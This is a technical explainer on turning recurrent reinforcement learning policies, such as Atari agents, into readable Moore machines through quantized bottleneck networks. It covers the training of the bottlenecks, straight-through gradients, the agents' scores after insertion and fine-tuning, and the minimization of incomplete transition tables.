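# Extracting Moore machines from recurrent reinforcement learning policies with quantized bottlenecks

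## Recurrent policies, their memory, and Moore machines

Quantized bottleneck insertion turns a trained neural network that controls an agent into a finite-state machine, which has a list of states, each with an action attached, and a table of which state follows which. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) introduced it in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* for recurrent policies, which are networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next. The memory is a vector of real numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at it what the network has stored. The method passes this vector through a quantized bottleneck, a layer whose units can take only a few values, so every memory becomes one of a finite set of codes. A person can then list the codes and the transitions between them.

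Some of the extracted machines were tiny. The machine for an agent with a perfect score at the Atari game Pong had three states and used no memory, choosing each action from the current screen alone. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) later analyzed Pong agents in a different way and found a policy that ignores the screen. The two descriptions are nearly opposite, yet both policies play perfectly. Explaining this requires exact definitions of the memory, the machine, and what it means for a policy to use its memory or its observations.

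### Policies and partial observability

A policy is a rule that picks an action at each time step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the rule by trial and error to increase the total reward. If the agent receives the complete state of its environment at every step, the policy can simply map states to actions (or to probabilities over actions), because once the current state is known, the past gives no further information about the future. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process.

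In most environments, the agent doesn't see the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has a state $s_t$, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which depends on the state and may omit parts of it. Two states that require different actions can then produce the same observation, and a policy that uses only the current observation can't choose correctly in both. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives Pong as an example. A single screen shows the positions of the ball and paddles but not the ball's direction, which determines the best place for the paddle. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the game Battleship in which the only observation is whether the last shot hit. A player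 with no memory of earlier shots has no way to avoid firing at the same square twice.

One remedy is to give the policy a fixed window of recent observations. The Deep Q-Network, an Atari agent, received the last four screens, and Hausknecht and Stone could not find a game in its original 49-game test set that was still partially observable with four screens. The other remedy is to give the network a memory that it updates itself. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of the Deep Q-Network with a recurrent layer and fed it a single screen at a time. The recurrent agent still played well on a variant of Pong that blanks each screen with probability 0.5, and individual units in its recurrent layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

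Recurrent policies do not necessarily rely on their memory. Across nine ordinary Atari games, the recurrent network did about as well on average as the four-screen network, with a large win on Frostbite (2,875 points against 519) and a large loss on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). Tao and colleagues trained agents to control simulated walking bodies. On two of them, Ant and Walker, recurrent agents that received only positions beat memoryless agents that received everything, so any benefit from recurrence went beyond supplying the missing information. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports a worse case, in which networks with memory assign value to irrelevant history, which then corrupts the policy. Determining what a policy's memory does therefore requires examining the memory itself, not only the score.

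### How a recurrent policy runs

The memory of a recurrent policy is its hidden state, a vector $h_t$. Koul and colleagues break each time step into three operations:

- The network computes observation features $f_t$ from the raw observation $o_t$. For images, a convolutional network does this.
- It chooses an action, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$, where $\pi$ is often a single linear layer followed by a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities.
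- It updates the memory, $h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$.

The transition function $\delta$ is usually a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, set out the GRU in four lines. With the observation features as its input, they are:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z f_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

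$$r_t = \sigma(W_r f_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W f_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the matrices $W$ and $U$ hold the learned weights. In the last line, the new memory is a blend of the old memory and a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ sets the proportions separately for each entry. A gate near 0 leaves the entry almost unchanged, so the memory can keep information for many steps, and a gate near 1 mostly replaces the entry with the candidate. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate. Since the candidate always lies between −1 and 1, a memory that starts at zero stays in that range.

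The GRU in Koul and colleagues' Atari agents had 32 units, so the whole memory was only 32 numbers between −1 and 1. But each number depends on all the others at the previous step, and no one assigned any of them a meaning.

In the definitions below, the observation at time $t$ first updates the memory, and the new memory then determines the action. Koul and colleagues use this order when they record runs to build a machine. Each record holds the old memory, the new observation, the new memory and the action chosen after the update. The GRU equations above number their steps the same way. Read literally, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$ followed by $h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$ gives a different order, in which the policy chooses its action before the observation at time $t$ has any effect, so it could not react to the current screen.

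### Moore machines

A Moore machine, after Edward F. Moore, who described it in 1956, does the same job with finite parts. It consists of

- a finite set of states $\hat{H}$, with an initial state $\hat{h}_0$,
- a finite set of observation symbols $\hat{O}$,
- a finite set of actions $A$,
- a transition function $\hat{\delta}: \hat{H} \times \hat{O} \to \hat{H}$, which gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol,
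- an output map $\hat{\pi}: \hat{H} \to A$, which attaches one action to each state.

The hats mark discrete counterparts of the continuous quantities: $\hat{\delta}$ plays the part of the GRU, and $\hat{\pi}$ that of the action layer.

For a small example, take an agent that watches a signal lamp. The lamp is dark, red or green, and the agent can wait, go left or go right. The machine has the three states W, L and R, starts in W, and has this transition table:

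| State (action) | dark | red | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (wait) | W | L | R |
| L (left) | L | L | R |
| R (right) | R | L | R |

Suppose the lamp shows dark, red, dark, green, dark. The agent starts in state W, where "dark" leads back to W, and it waits. "Red" leads to L, and the agent goes left. The next "dark" keeps it in L, so it goes left again. "Green" leads to R, and the agent goes right. The final "dark" keeps it in R, so it goes right again. The agent responds to the three dark observations with three different actions because its state stores the last colour the lamp showed.

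A Mealy machine attaches actions to transitions instead of states, so the action depends on both the current state and the input symbol. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer this type of controller because it needs fewer memory nodes. A policy that needs no memory is a Mealy machine with one state, but as a Moore machine it needs a state for every action it takes, because each state has only one action. A Moore machine with three states can therefore represent a policy that takes three actions and uses no memory.

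### Reactive policies, open-loop policies, and policies that use both

A reactive policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. An open-loop policy ignores its observations, so its actions depend only on the time step or on a memory that moves through a fixed sequence. The lamp machine is neither, because it needs both the lamp's current signal and a memory of what the lamp showed earlier. Koul and colleagues built three small test environments, called Amnesia, Blind and Tracker, to call for these three behaviours.

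In a transition table the difference is visible at a glance. Here are two more machines with the same states, symbols and actions as before:

| State (action) | Reactive: dark | Reactive: red | Reactive: green | Open-loop: dark | Open-loop: red | Open-loop: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (wait) | W | L | R | L | L | L |
| L (left) | W | L | R | R | R | R |
| R (right) | W | L | R | W | W | W |

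In the reactive machine every column is constant, so each symbol leads to the same state regardless of the previous one, that is, $\hat{\delta}(s, o) = \hat{\delta}(s', o)$ for all states $s$ and $s'$. On the same five lamp signals the agent waits, goes left, waits, goes right and waits. The machine changes state as it runs, but its state depends only on the latest lamp signal.

In the open-loop machine every row is constant, so $\hat{\delta}(s, o) = \hat{\delta}(s, o')$ for all symbols $o$ and $o'$. The agent goes left, goes right, waits, and starts again, whatever the lamp shows. All three symbols could be merged into one without changing its behavior. The original lamp machine fits neither pattern. None of its rows is constant, and although "red" and "green" each lead to a single state from every state, "dark" leads to a different state from each. A machine with only one state fits both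 patterns, and its policy always takes the same action.

The test is reliable only after equivalent states have been merged. If a machine has several states that behave identically, a reactive policy's table can have columns that contain different states even though the resulting actions agree. Tables built from recorded runs also have gaps. If the lamp never turned green while the machine was in state L, that cell is empty and can't rule out either pattern, so a table with enough empty cells may be compatible with both.

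Partial observability is a property of the task, and a policy trained on such a task may or may not use memory. Koul and colleagues' Pong agent received one screen at a time, and by Hausknecht and Stone's argument a single screen does not show the ball's direction, but the Moore machine extracted from the agent was reactive. Either the agent found a way to win without knowing where the ball was heading, or the machine leaves out something the agent relies on.

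### The hypothesis behind the method

Koul and colleagues hypothesize that in many cases "the continuous memory is capturing and updating one or more ...", which would explain how a vector of 32 real numbers could reduce to a handful of states. For the lamp agent, the concept would be the last colour shown. A GRU could store it as two or three clusters of vectors, where the small differences within a cluster don't affect behaviour. Koul and colleagues concede that not every recurrent policy will have such a compact representation.

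The hypothesis is trivial unless the machine is compact, because every finite run has a finite machine that reproduces it. A run of 1,000 steps passes through at most 1,001 memory vectors, and a machine with one state per vector reproduces that run exactly. But that machine is no easier to understand than a log of the run, so the hypothesis requires a much smaller one.

Theory doesn't guarantee that a small machine will be enough. Hudák and colleagues note that optimal policies for POMDPs may require infinite memory. The ideal summary of the past is a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state, and the number of beliefs an agent might reach grows exponentially with the number of steps. Near-optimal behaviour may need less memory. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a 2008 proof by Yu and Bertsekas that policies with a finite history can approximate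 the optimal deterministic policy arbitrarily closely, though that history may be long. In practice, Hudák and colleagues find that finite-state approximations of recurrent policies often perform comparably to the originals. This is encouraging for the weaker form of the hypothesis, which only requires the small machine to score about as well.

More direct evidence comes from *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026). The goals of its tasks are written as automata or formal languages, so every step has a correct discrete state. A linear classifier, trained and tested on 2,048 trajectories, recovered that state from the network's continuous hidden state with about 99.6% accuracy in two tasks with a four-legged robot. In a grid world that required a number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, the accuracy was 94.1%, with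 a spread of about 10 points. A weaker result is expected there, because no finite-state machine can recognize that language for strings of every length. However, these tasks were designed with discrete states, and Pong was not. The classifier results also don't show whether the policy could run on the discrete state alone.

Quantized bottleneck insertion tests whether a policy can work with discrete memory by making it do so. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers had extracted automata from recurrent networks, mostly networks trained to accept or reject strings of a formal language. They typically divided the memory space into grid cells or clusters and then minimized the resulting automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used L\*, a classical algorithm that learns an automaton through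 queries about whether particular strings belong to the language and whether its current guess is correct. The trained network supplies the answers, with the help of a finite abstraction for the second kind of query. These methods produce a separate automaton that serves as a proxy for the network and accepts or rejects strings, whereas a policy has to output actions. Koul and colleagues put the discrete elements inside the network, on the paths that carry $f_t$ and $h_t$. The result, which they call a Moore machine network, is still a neural network that can play the game, so its score can be compared directly with the original's, and ordinary gradient training can repair damage caused by the insertion. They start from a trained policy because they could not train high-performing networks of this kind from scratch on Atari. The table they write out afterwards is separate from this network,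 so Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists the method among surrogate models, which are readable policies that imitate an opaque one.

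## Training quantized bottlenecks and inserting them into the policy

Koul and colleagues run a trained recurrent policy in its environment and record the observation, the features and the hidden state at every step, as triples $(o_t, f_t, h_t)$. They train two more networks on these records, one to discretize the features and one to discretize the hidden state. They insert the first where the features enter the recurrent layer and the second where the hidden state passes to the next time step. If the score drops, they train the combined network to imitate the original policy. None of this additional training uses the game's reward.

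### Recording the runs

The recorded runs determine which memories the new networks learn to reproduce, and a good policy visits only a narrow range of them. The Atari games in these experiments are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same screens. An agent that always took its most probable action would therefore play each game identically every time.

For Atari, Koul and colleagues therefore added noise to the recorded episodes. In each one, the agent follows the policy for a random number of steps. After that, it picks a random action with probability ε = 0.3 at each step and follows the policy otherwise. In Pong, where the agent has three actions, a random pick matches the policy's action a third of the time, so about one in five of these later actions differs from the policy's.

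The stretch of normal play takes the agent to later stages of the game, and the random actions then lead it to varied situations around them. An agent that took a random action every three or four steps from the first screen would seldom get far. Koul and colleagues found that this procedure made training more robust. The variety probably also helps later, because a policy with imperfect bottlenecks drifts slightly off the original's path and reaches memories that the original would never have produced on its own.

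### An autoencoder with three-valued units

A quantized bottleneck network, or QBN, is an autoencoder, a network that learns to output a copy of its own input after passing it through a middle layer. An encoder $E$ maps the input $x$ to the middle layer, the function *quantize* rounds each unit there to −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the input from the rounded values:

$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$$

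Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between $b(x)$ and $x$, over all recorded vectors. The rounded values are the discrete code, and two inputs with the same code produce the same output. Koul and colleagues train one QBN, $b_f$, on the features and another, $b_h$, on the hidden states.

Each quantized unit takes one of three values so that a person can read it as having a negative, a positive or no influence. The extracted Moore machine does not use this reading, because each whole code becomes a single symbol.

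The encoder for the features has one layer of tanh units, four times as many as there are code units, followed by the code units. The encoder for the Atari agents' hidden states is deeper. With 64 code units, its layers have 512, 256 and 64 units, and the decoder mirrors them. $b_h$ has about 328,000 weights, while the GRU whose 32-number memory it encodes has about 12,700.

In the Atari agents, the bottleneck's middle layer mainly discretizes its input rather than compressing it, since the layer is at least as wide as the input. The hidden state has 32 numbers, and its code has 64 or 128 units. Four convolutional layers each halve the width and height of the 80 × 80 screen, leaving a 5 × 5 grid with 4 channels, or 100 features. The code for these features has 100 or 400 units. Without rounding, an autoencoder this wide could in principle pass its input through unchanged.

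If the encoder gave two three-valued units to each of the 32 numbers, it could distinguish nine levels of each, and with four units it could distinguish 81, though it can divide the units in any other way. In total, 64 units allow $3^{64}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$, different codes. The reconstruction error does not favour using few of them, yet the Atari agents visited at most a few thousand. Koul and colleagues used codes narrower than the memory only on some smaller problems, with four code units for a GRU of eight in the synthetic environments and eight for a GRU of ten in tasks that required accepting or rejecting strings.

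### Holding a unit at zero

Rounding to −1, 0 or 1 requires an input between −1 and 1. The tanh function has that range, but its slope near zero is close to 1, so even small corrections during training push a unit away from 0. Koul and colleagues use a different activation:

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

Its slope is $1.5\,(\text{sech}^2 x - \text{sech}^2 3x)$. At $x = 0$ both terms equal 1 and cancel, so the slope is 0. Near zero the function is approximately $4x^3$, which is very flat. It approaches 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for large positive $x$ and −1 for large negative $x$. The curve therefore has three nearly flat regions joined by smooth transitions, one region for each value of the code.

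| Input $x$ | $\tanh(x)$ | rounds to | slope | $\phi(x)$ | rounds to | slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.11 |

With $\phi$, inputs between about -0.8 and 0.8 round to 0, compared with about -0.55 to 0.55 for tanh. The difference in slope matters more. At $x = 0.1$, a correction passes through $\phi$ at about a ninth of the strength it would have with tanh, so it takes many corrections in the same direction to move the unit off 0. This also makes it slow to correct a unit that is at 0 by mistake.

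### Passing gradients through the rounding

A network learns by computing how a small change in each weight would change the error. Because *quantize* rounds its input, it is a step function whose derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, every weight in the encoder would then receive a gradient of zero and never change.

Koul and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator. On the forward pass the network rounds as usual. On the backward pass it treats the rounding as if it had copied its input, with a derivative of 1. If $q$ is the rounded value and $L$ the error, the estimated gradient is

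$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} \cdot 1 \cdot \phi'(x)$$

The factor for the rounding is always 1, so any resistance to leaving 0 has to come from $\phi'(x)$.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave the estimator its name and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They call it "clearly a biased estimator", meaning it is wrong even on average. They write that it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that this is not guaranteed when the gradient passes back through more hidden layers.

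The bias can push a unit away from the best available output. In a toy example, one unit has a value $z$ before rounding, $\phi$ is omitted, and the decoder outputs the rounded value $q$ unchanged. The target is 0.4 and $z$ starts at 0.4, so $q = 0$ and the squared error is 0.16. This is the lowest possible error, because $q = 1$ would give 0.36. The true gradient is 0, but the straight-through gradient is $2(q - 0.4) = -0.8$, which pushes $z$ upward. With a step size of 0.1, $z$ moves to 0.48 and then to 0.56, where $q$ becomes 1 and the gradient estimate changes to +1.2. The next updates move $z$ to 0.44, 0.52 and back to 0.40, and the cycle repeats.

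The output averages exactly 0.4 over the five steps of this cycle, so the estimator does respond to the target. But at two of the five steps the unit has the worse code, and training could stop at either one. In a real QBN, the decoder's weights also change and can make 0 decode to a better value.

Units that switch on at random can also be trained with an unbiased estimator, which Bengio and colleagues compared with the straight-through estimator on handwritten digit recognition. The network trained with the straight-through estimator had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven networks they compared. The network trained with the unbiased estimator had an error of 1.89%, and its random units needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest of the network. This was one small experiment, but it helps explain why people accept the straight-through estimator's bias. Bengio and colleagues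 also tried multiplying the straight-through estimate by the slope of the unit's sigmoid activation, but got better results without this factor. QBNs keep the corresponding factor, $\phi'(x)$, because it holds a unit at 0.

The theory behind the straight-through estimator is still limited. *PARQ* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) disputes the usual justification, that the estimator approximates the derivative of the rounding, because that derivative is known exactly. It argues that replacing a derivative of 0 with 1 calls for scrutiny of the bias and the effect on stability. *PARQ* instead explains the method as accumulating gradients in a full-precision copy of the weights. This explanation applies to networks with rounded weights, whereas a QBN rounds activations, which the network recomputes for every input.

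Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, analyzes rounded activations. Ying notes that the straight-through gradient is generally neither the gradient of the network's error nor a subgradient, the equivalent of a gradient at a kink. But for a two-layer network with binary units, a particular error function and weights that start at zero, Ying proves that the updates exactly follow a subgradient of a different, well-behaved error. Under these conditions, the network classifies exactly as a linear classifier would. Earlier work that Ying reviews found that the estimator with a derivative of 1 can be unstable near certain minima. None of these results covers an autoencoder with three-valued units and several trained layers, so the evidence for using the estimator here is how well the resulting agents play.

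### Choosing which version to keep

Koul and colleagues report training each Atari bottleneck until its training error stopped improving. According to their code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, the program also inserts the current hidden-state QBN into the original policy after each pass over the data, runs the game, and saves the version with the best score. It then trains the feature QBN before inserting both.

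This selection could matter a good deal because reconstruction error weights every entry of the memory vector equally. A QBN may have a low average error and still lose the one difference that determines an action, which would show up in the game score. Selection also somewhat inflates the scores measured right after insertion, since they come from the best of many versions of the QBN.

### Insertion

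With the observation updating the memory before the agent acts, the policy with both QBNs in place runs as follows:

$$\bar f_t = b_f(f_t), \qquad h_t = \delta(\bar f_t, \bar h_{t-1}), \qquad \bar h_t = b_h(h_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(\bar h_t)$$

The bars mark reconstructed vectors. If both QBNs reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the policy would behave exactly as before. The action layer has to read $\bar h_t$ rather than $h_t$, because otherwise the action could depend on details that the code leaves out, and a machine with one action per state could not represent the policy.

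The network now has a finite memory in the strict sense. Write $\hat f_t$ and $\hat h_t$ for the codes, and $E_h$, $D_h$ and $D_f$ for the encoder and decoders of the two QBNs. Substituting one step into the next gives

$$\hat h_t = \text{quantize}\big(E_h(\delta(D_f(\hat f_t), D_h(\hat h_{t-1})))\big)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the previous memory code and the current observation code, so the same pair always leads to the same next code. This mapping is the transition function $\hat\delta$ of a Moore machine, computed by a network instead of looked up in a table. Even a badly trained QBN with poor reconstruction yields a finite-state machine, although that machine plays badly.

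Reconstruction errors can build up because $\bar h_t$ goes into the next update, so its error affects every later memory. The two QBNs also add to each other's errors. In Tracker, a synthetic environment that requires both memory and observations, Koul and colleagues inserted QBNs with four code units each. The agent's performance stayed perfect with either QBN alone but fell to 98% with both, and further training did not restore it. In Blind, where the agent needs only memory, one pair of QBNs reduced the score to 78%, but further training restored it to 100%.

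### Fine-tuning on the action distribution

When inserting the bottlenecks lowers the score, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the Moore machine network on recorded runs of the original policy. They train it to match the probability that the original policy assigns to each action. They also tried training it to output the same single action as the original, but found this significantly less stable. They don't explain the instability, which may come from the gradients.

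Suppose the original policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the discretized network matches them exactly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the scores that enter the softmax is the network's probabilities minus the target. If the target is the original policy's distribution, the gradient is zero and the network doesn't change. If the target is only the first action, written as (1, 0, 0), the gradient is (−0.60, 0.35, 0.25), and training moves the network away from the original policy.

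The problem is worse when the original policy gives actions almost equal probabilities, as it does at the many moments in a game when the choice hardly matters. A tiny difference in memory can then change which action is most probable. Training on single actions would force the codes to separate memories that produce nearly the same probabilities.

Imitation also suits Koul and colleagues' goal of representing the original policy, because further training on reward could produce a network that plays better but no longer explains that policy. However, the fine-tuned network learns from situations that the original reached, and its own mistakes may lead it into different ones.

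### What the Atari agents lost and recovered

The scores below are for 64 code units for the memory and 100 for the features. A dash means that fine-tuning was unnecessary.

| Game | Original policy | After insertion | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | – |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | – |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 |

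Four of the six agents kept their full score. Freeway is weak evidence because that agent pressed Up at every step, so any code would have preserved its behaviour. Pong and Boxing are better tests, and insertion alone lowered the scores in those games by only a few points.

The agent's score in Breakout fell to 4% of its original value after insertion and recovered to 55%. In Space Invaders it fell to 29% and recovered to 73%. Koul and colleagues traced the remaining loss to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, the agent has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original policy presses it, but the discretized agent doesn't, and the game times out.

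Rare steps have little weight in training. If the agent needs to press the button once in a run of 2,000 steps to reach the second board, that step has only a two-thousandth of the weight in the average reconstruction error. A QBN can therefore reconstruct it badly and still have a low average error. Fine-tuning also averages over the recorded steps, so it has the same problem.

The recorded Breakout runs may have been too short to reach an empty board. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists a maximum number of steps for generating data, which the authors set to 100 in most experiments. At four frames per step, that is about seven seconds of play, which is not enough to clear the board if the limit applies to whole runs and the authors kept it for Breakout. Neither condition is clear from the documentation, which advises users to adapt the number to their environment.

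Larger codes did not solve the problem. With 128 and 400 units, the Breakout agent scored 85 after insertion, compared with 32 for the smaller code, but only 379 after fine-tuning. In Space Invaders, the four combinations of sizes ended with scores between 1,040 and 1,430, in no clear order. This fits the rare-state explanation, because extra code units don't help with situations that are rare in the training data.

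Danesh and colleagues' later discretized Space Invaders agents scored 1,820, matching the original policy's score in the earlier paper, even with only 32 code units for the memory and 50 for the features. This also shows that three-valued codes need not lower the score on Space Invaders. Their Breakout agents scored 404 with both sizes they tried, still far below 773. The code's documentation also reports a seventh game from the original project, Chopper Command, where the discretized agent scored 4,000 and the original 5,300.

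These gaps limit what can be learned about the original policy from an extracted machine. A machine extracted from the 423-point Breakout agent stalls after the first board. It may accurately represent how the agent plays up to that point, but it leaves out what the agent does next.

### Why the method needs a trained policy

In principle, standard reinforcement learning could train a Moore machine network from the start, without a finished policy, because the straight-through estimator supplies gradients for the three-valued units. Koul and colleagues found this quite difficult on non-trivial problems, even where an ordinary recurrent network learned with relative ease. They give no scores for the failed attempts on Atari. Their code still has options for starting the recurrent network or the bottlenecks from scratch.

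Training in stages makes each step easier. A network with discrete units trained from scratch must learn what to remember while also learning to store it in those units, with only a noisy reward signal that reaches them through a biased gradient. A QBN is trained to reproduce its input, so the correct output is always known. It also learns from one vector at a time, without needing information about earlier ones. Koul and colleagues report that, for this reason, QBN training was extremely fast compared with training the recurrent policy in the synthetic environments.

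Fine-tuning partly brings back the harder problem. If the gradient runs back through several time steps, it passes through the rounding at each one, and Bengio and colleagues' guarantee about its sign no longer applies. But the network starts fine-tuning close to a working solution and has the original policy's probabilities as a target at every step.

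## Recording the transition table and minimizing the machine

Koul and colleagues turn the Moore machine network into a machine that a person can read by running it, recording its transitions in a table, and then merging states and observation symbols to shrink the table. For one of their Pong agents, merging reduces the machine from 373 states to three.

### From runs to a table

Koul and colleagues build the table from records of the form $(\hat h_{t-1}, \hat f_t, \hat h_t, a_t)$, one for each step of a run:

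- Each distinct memory code becomes a state, with one row in the table. Their number is $p$.
- Each distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol, with one column. Their number is $q$.
- For each record, the new state goes into the cell at the previous state's row and the symbol's column.
- Each state gets the action that the network chose from its memory code.

Each cell of the transition table has only one possible entry, because the same pair of codes always leads to the same next code. The action is also unique as long as the network always takes the most probable action instead of sampling one.

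Each whole code becomes a single symbol, so later merging depends only on actions and transitions, not on how similar two codes are.

### Most of the cells are empty

The Pong agent with 64 memory code units and 400 feature code units visited 373 memory codes and produced 372 feature codes, so its table has 373 × 372 = 138,756 cells. Koul and colleagues don't report how many were filled, but the number must be small, because each step fills at most one new cell and replaying the deterministic game in the same way adds none. A run of 2,000 steps could fill at most 1.4% of the table. If the same symbol always followed a given state, only 373 cells, or 0.27%, would be filled.

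The larger machines have even emptier transition tables. One Boxing agent has 2,621 states and 2,605 symbols, so its table has 6.8 million cells, and filling one per state would fill 0.04% of them. The synthetic environments are very different. A machine for Amnesia, which has random observations, has seven states and five symbols, and long runs probably fill most of its 35 cells.

An empty cell may stand for a combination that is impossible in the game or one that the agent might meet after a slightly different start.

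Koul and colleagues construct the transition function from the recorded data. One could also use the network to fill the cell for a memory code and a feature code that never occurred together, by decoding both, running the GRU on them and reading off the next code. But that code might not be in the table, and the network never trained on the combination.

### Merging states in a table with gaps

In a complete table, two states are equivalent if they have the same action and every symbol takes them to equivalent states. Equivalence divides the states into separate classes (Portland State University, lecture notes on state minimization), and the minimal machine has one state for each class.

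Gaps make the problem harder. Koul and colleagues use a method that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for switching circuits. It replaces equivalence with a weaker relation, compatibility. Two states $s$ and $s'$ are compatible if

- $\hat\pi(s) = \hat\pi(s')$, so they have the same action, and
- for every symbol $o$ with an entry in both rows, the next states $\hat\delta(s, o)$ and $\hat\delta(s', o)$ are also compatible.

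An empty cell never causes a conflict, so the method is free to treat it as holding whatever entry suits the merger.

Ebersole and Lecoq (1968), in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines*, describe the procedure in enough detail to follow by hand. They wrote their program at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which used it to design support equipment for a spacecraft computer. It has three steps:

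1. Find the compatible pairs. Strike out every pair of states with conflicting outputs, then every pair that some symbol takes to a pair already struck out. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.
2. Combine the pairs into maximal compatibles. These are sets in which every two states are compatible and to which no further state can be added.
3. Choose some of these sets, or subsets of them, as the states of the new machine. Together they must include every old state. They must also be closed, which means that for each set and each symbol, all the recorded next states lie together in one of the chosen sets. Otherwise the new machine would have no single next state to go to.

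A collection that meets both conditions in the last step is called a closed cover. The closed cover with the fewest sets gives the smallest machine.

Ebersole and Lecoq's example has six states and therefore 15 pairs. Five pairs have conflicting outputs, and another five are incompatible because they lead to a conflicting pair. The remaining five pairs, 1–5, 3–4, 3–5, 3–6 and 4–5, are compatible, so the maximal compatibles are {1, 5}, {2}, {3, 4, 5} and {3, 6}. State 3 is compatible with both 4 and 6, although 4 and 6 are incompatible. This can't happen in a complete table, because two states that are equivalent to a third are also equivalent to each other.

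For the same reason, the smallest machine may not be unique. Suppose states A, B and C all have the action "up". Symbol $o$ takes A to another "up" state and C to a "down" state, and B never occurred with $o$. If nothing else separates them, B can merge with A or with C, but A and C can't merge. The two resulting machines are the same size but differ in what the agent does when it receives $o$ in state B, which the recorded runs don't show. Ebersole and Lecoq's program had its user type in any choices that required trial and error as it ran.

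This freedom is harmless for a circuit designer. In Ebersole and Lecoq's shift register example, the blank entries stand for transitions that cannot occur, so the designer can fill them in whatever way uses the fewest parts. In a table extracted from an agent, most blanks stand for transitions that nobody has seen. The procedure treats both kinds of blank the same way, but how it fills the unseen transitions can change the agent's behavior.

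### How hard it is to find the smallest machine

Paull and Unger wrote that no simple extension of the methods for complete tables would solve the general problem, and later work confirmed that it is hard. In *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines*, Pfleeger (1973) showed that deciding whether a given machine can be reduced to $k$ states is "polynomial complete", the older term for NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in the size of the table. The result holds both when the algorithm may only fill in empty cells and when it may split a state between several sets, as with state 3 above. According to the documentation of *MeMin*, a minimization program from Saarland University, a Mealy machine can be minimized efficiently if it is complete, but the problem is NP-complete if it has gaps.

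Paull and Unger tried their method on about two dozen tables with up to about 15 rows, and no solution took more than two hours. A table with 15 rows has 105 pairs of states, while the Pong table has 69,378. A modern computer can easily check that many pairs, but the last step is hard because the number of possible covers can grow exponentially. *MeMin* computes part of the solution with a fast algorithm, then passes the rest to a general-purpose logic solver.

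Minimization is NP-complete in general, but some tables are easy to minimize. Each action needs its own state, so a three-state machine for a Pong agent that uses three actions is as small as possible. This bound doesn't show whether the Breakout machines are minimal, because they have between 8 and 11 states and the agent has only four actions. For Breakout, "minimal" may mean only the smallest machine that the program found.

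### Merging observation symbols

Standard minimization reduces the number of states but not the number of inputs. Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols whose columns in the transition table are identical. Their conference poster shows this as a separate step after the states have been merged. Merging states first makes more columns identical, because entries that referred to different states may now refer to the same one. This accounts for most of the reduction from 372 symbols to 10 in the Pong machine.

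In a complete table, merging identical columns loses nothing, since the machine responds to those symbols in the same way in every state. With gaps, the result depends on whether an empty cell counts as matching a full one. In the Pong machine, the program evidently kept two columns apart if their gaps were in different places. Koul and colleagues report that each symbol in this machine always leads to one particular state, whatever the current state. With three states, only three different complete columns of this kind are possible. The machine has ten symbols, all with different columns, so at least seven of the columns must still have gaps. If the program had treated empty cells as free choices here too, three symbols would have been enough.

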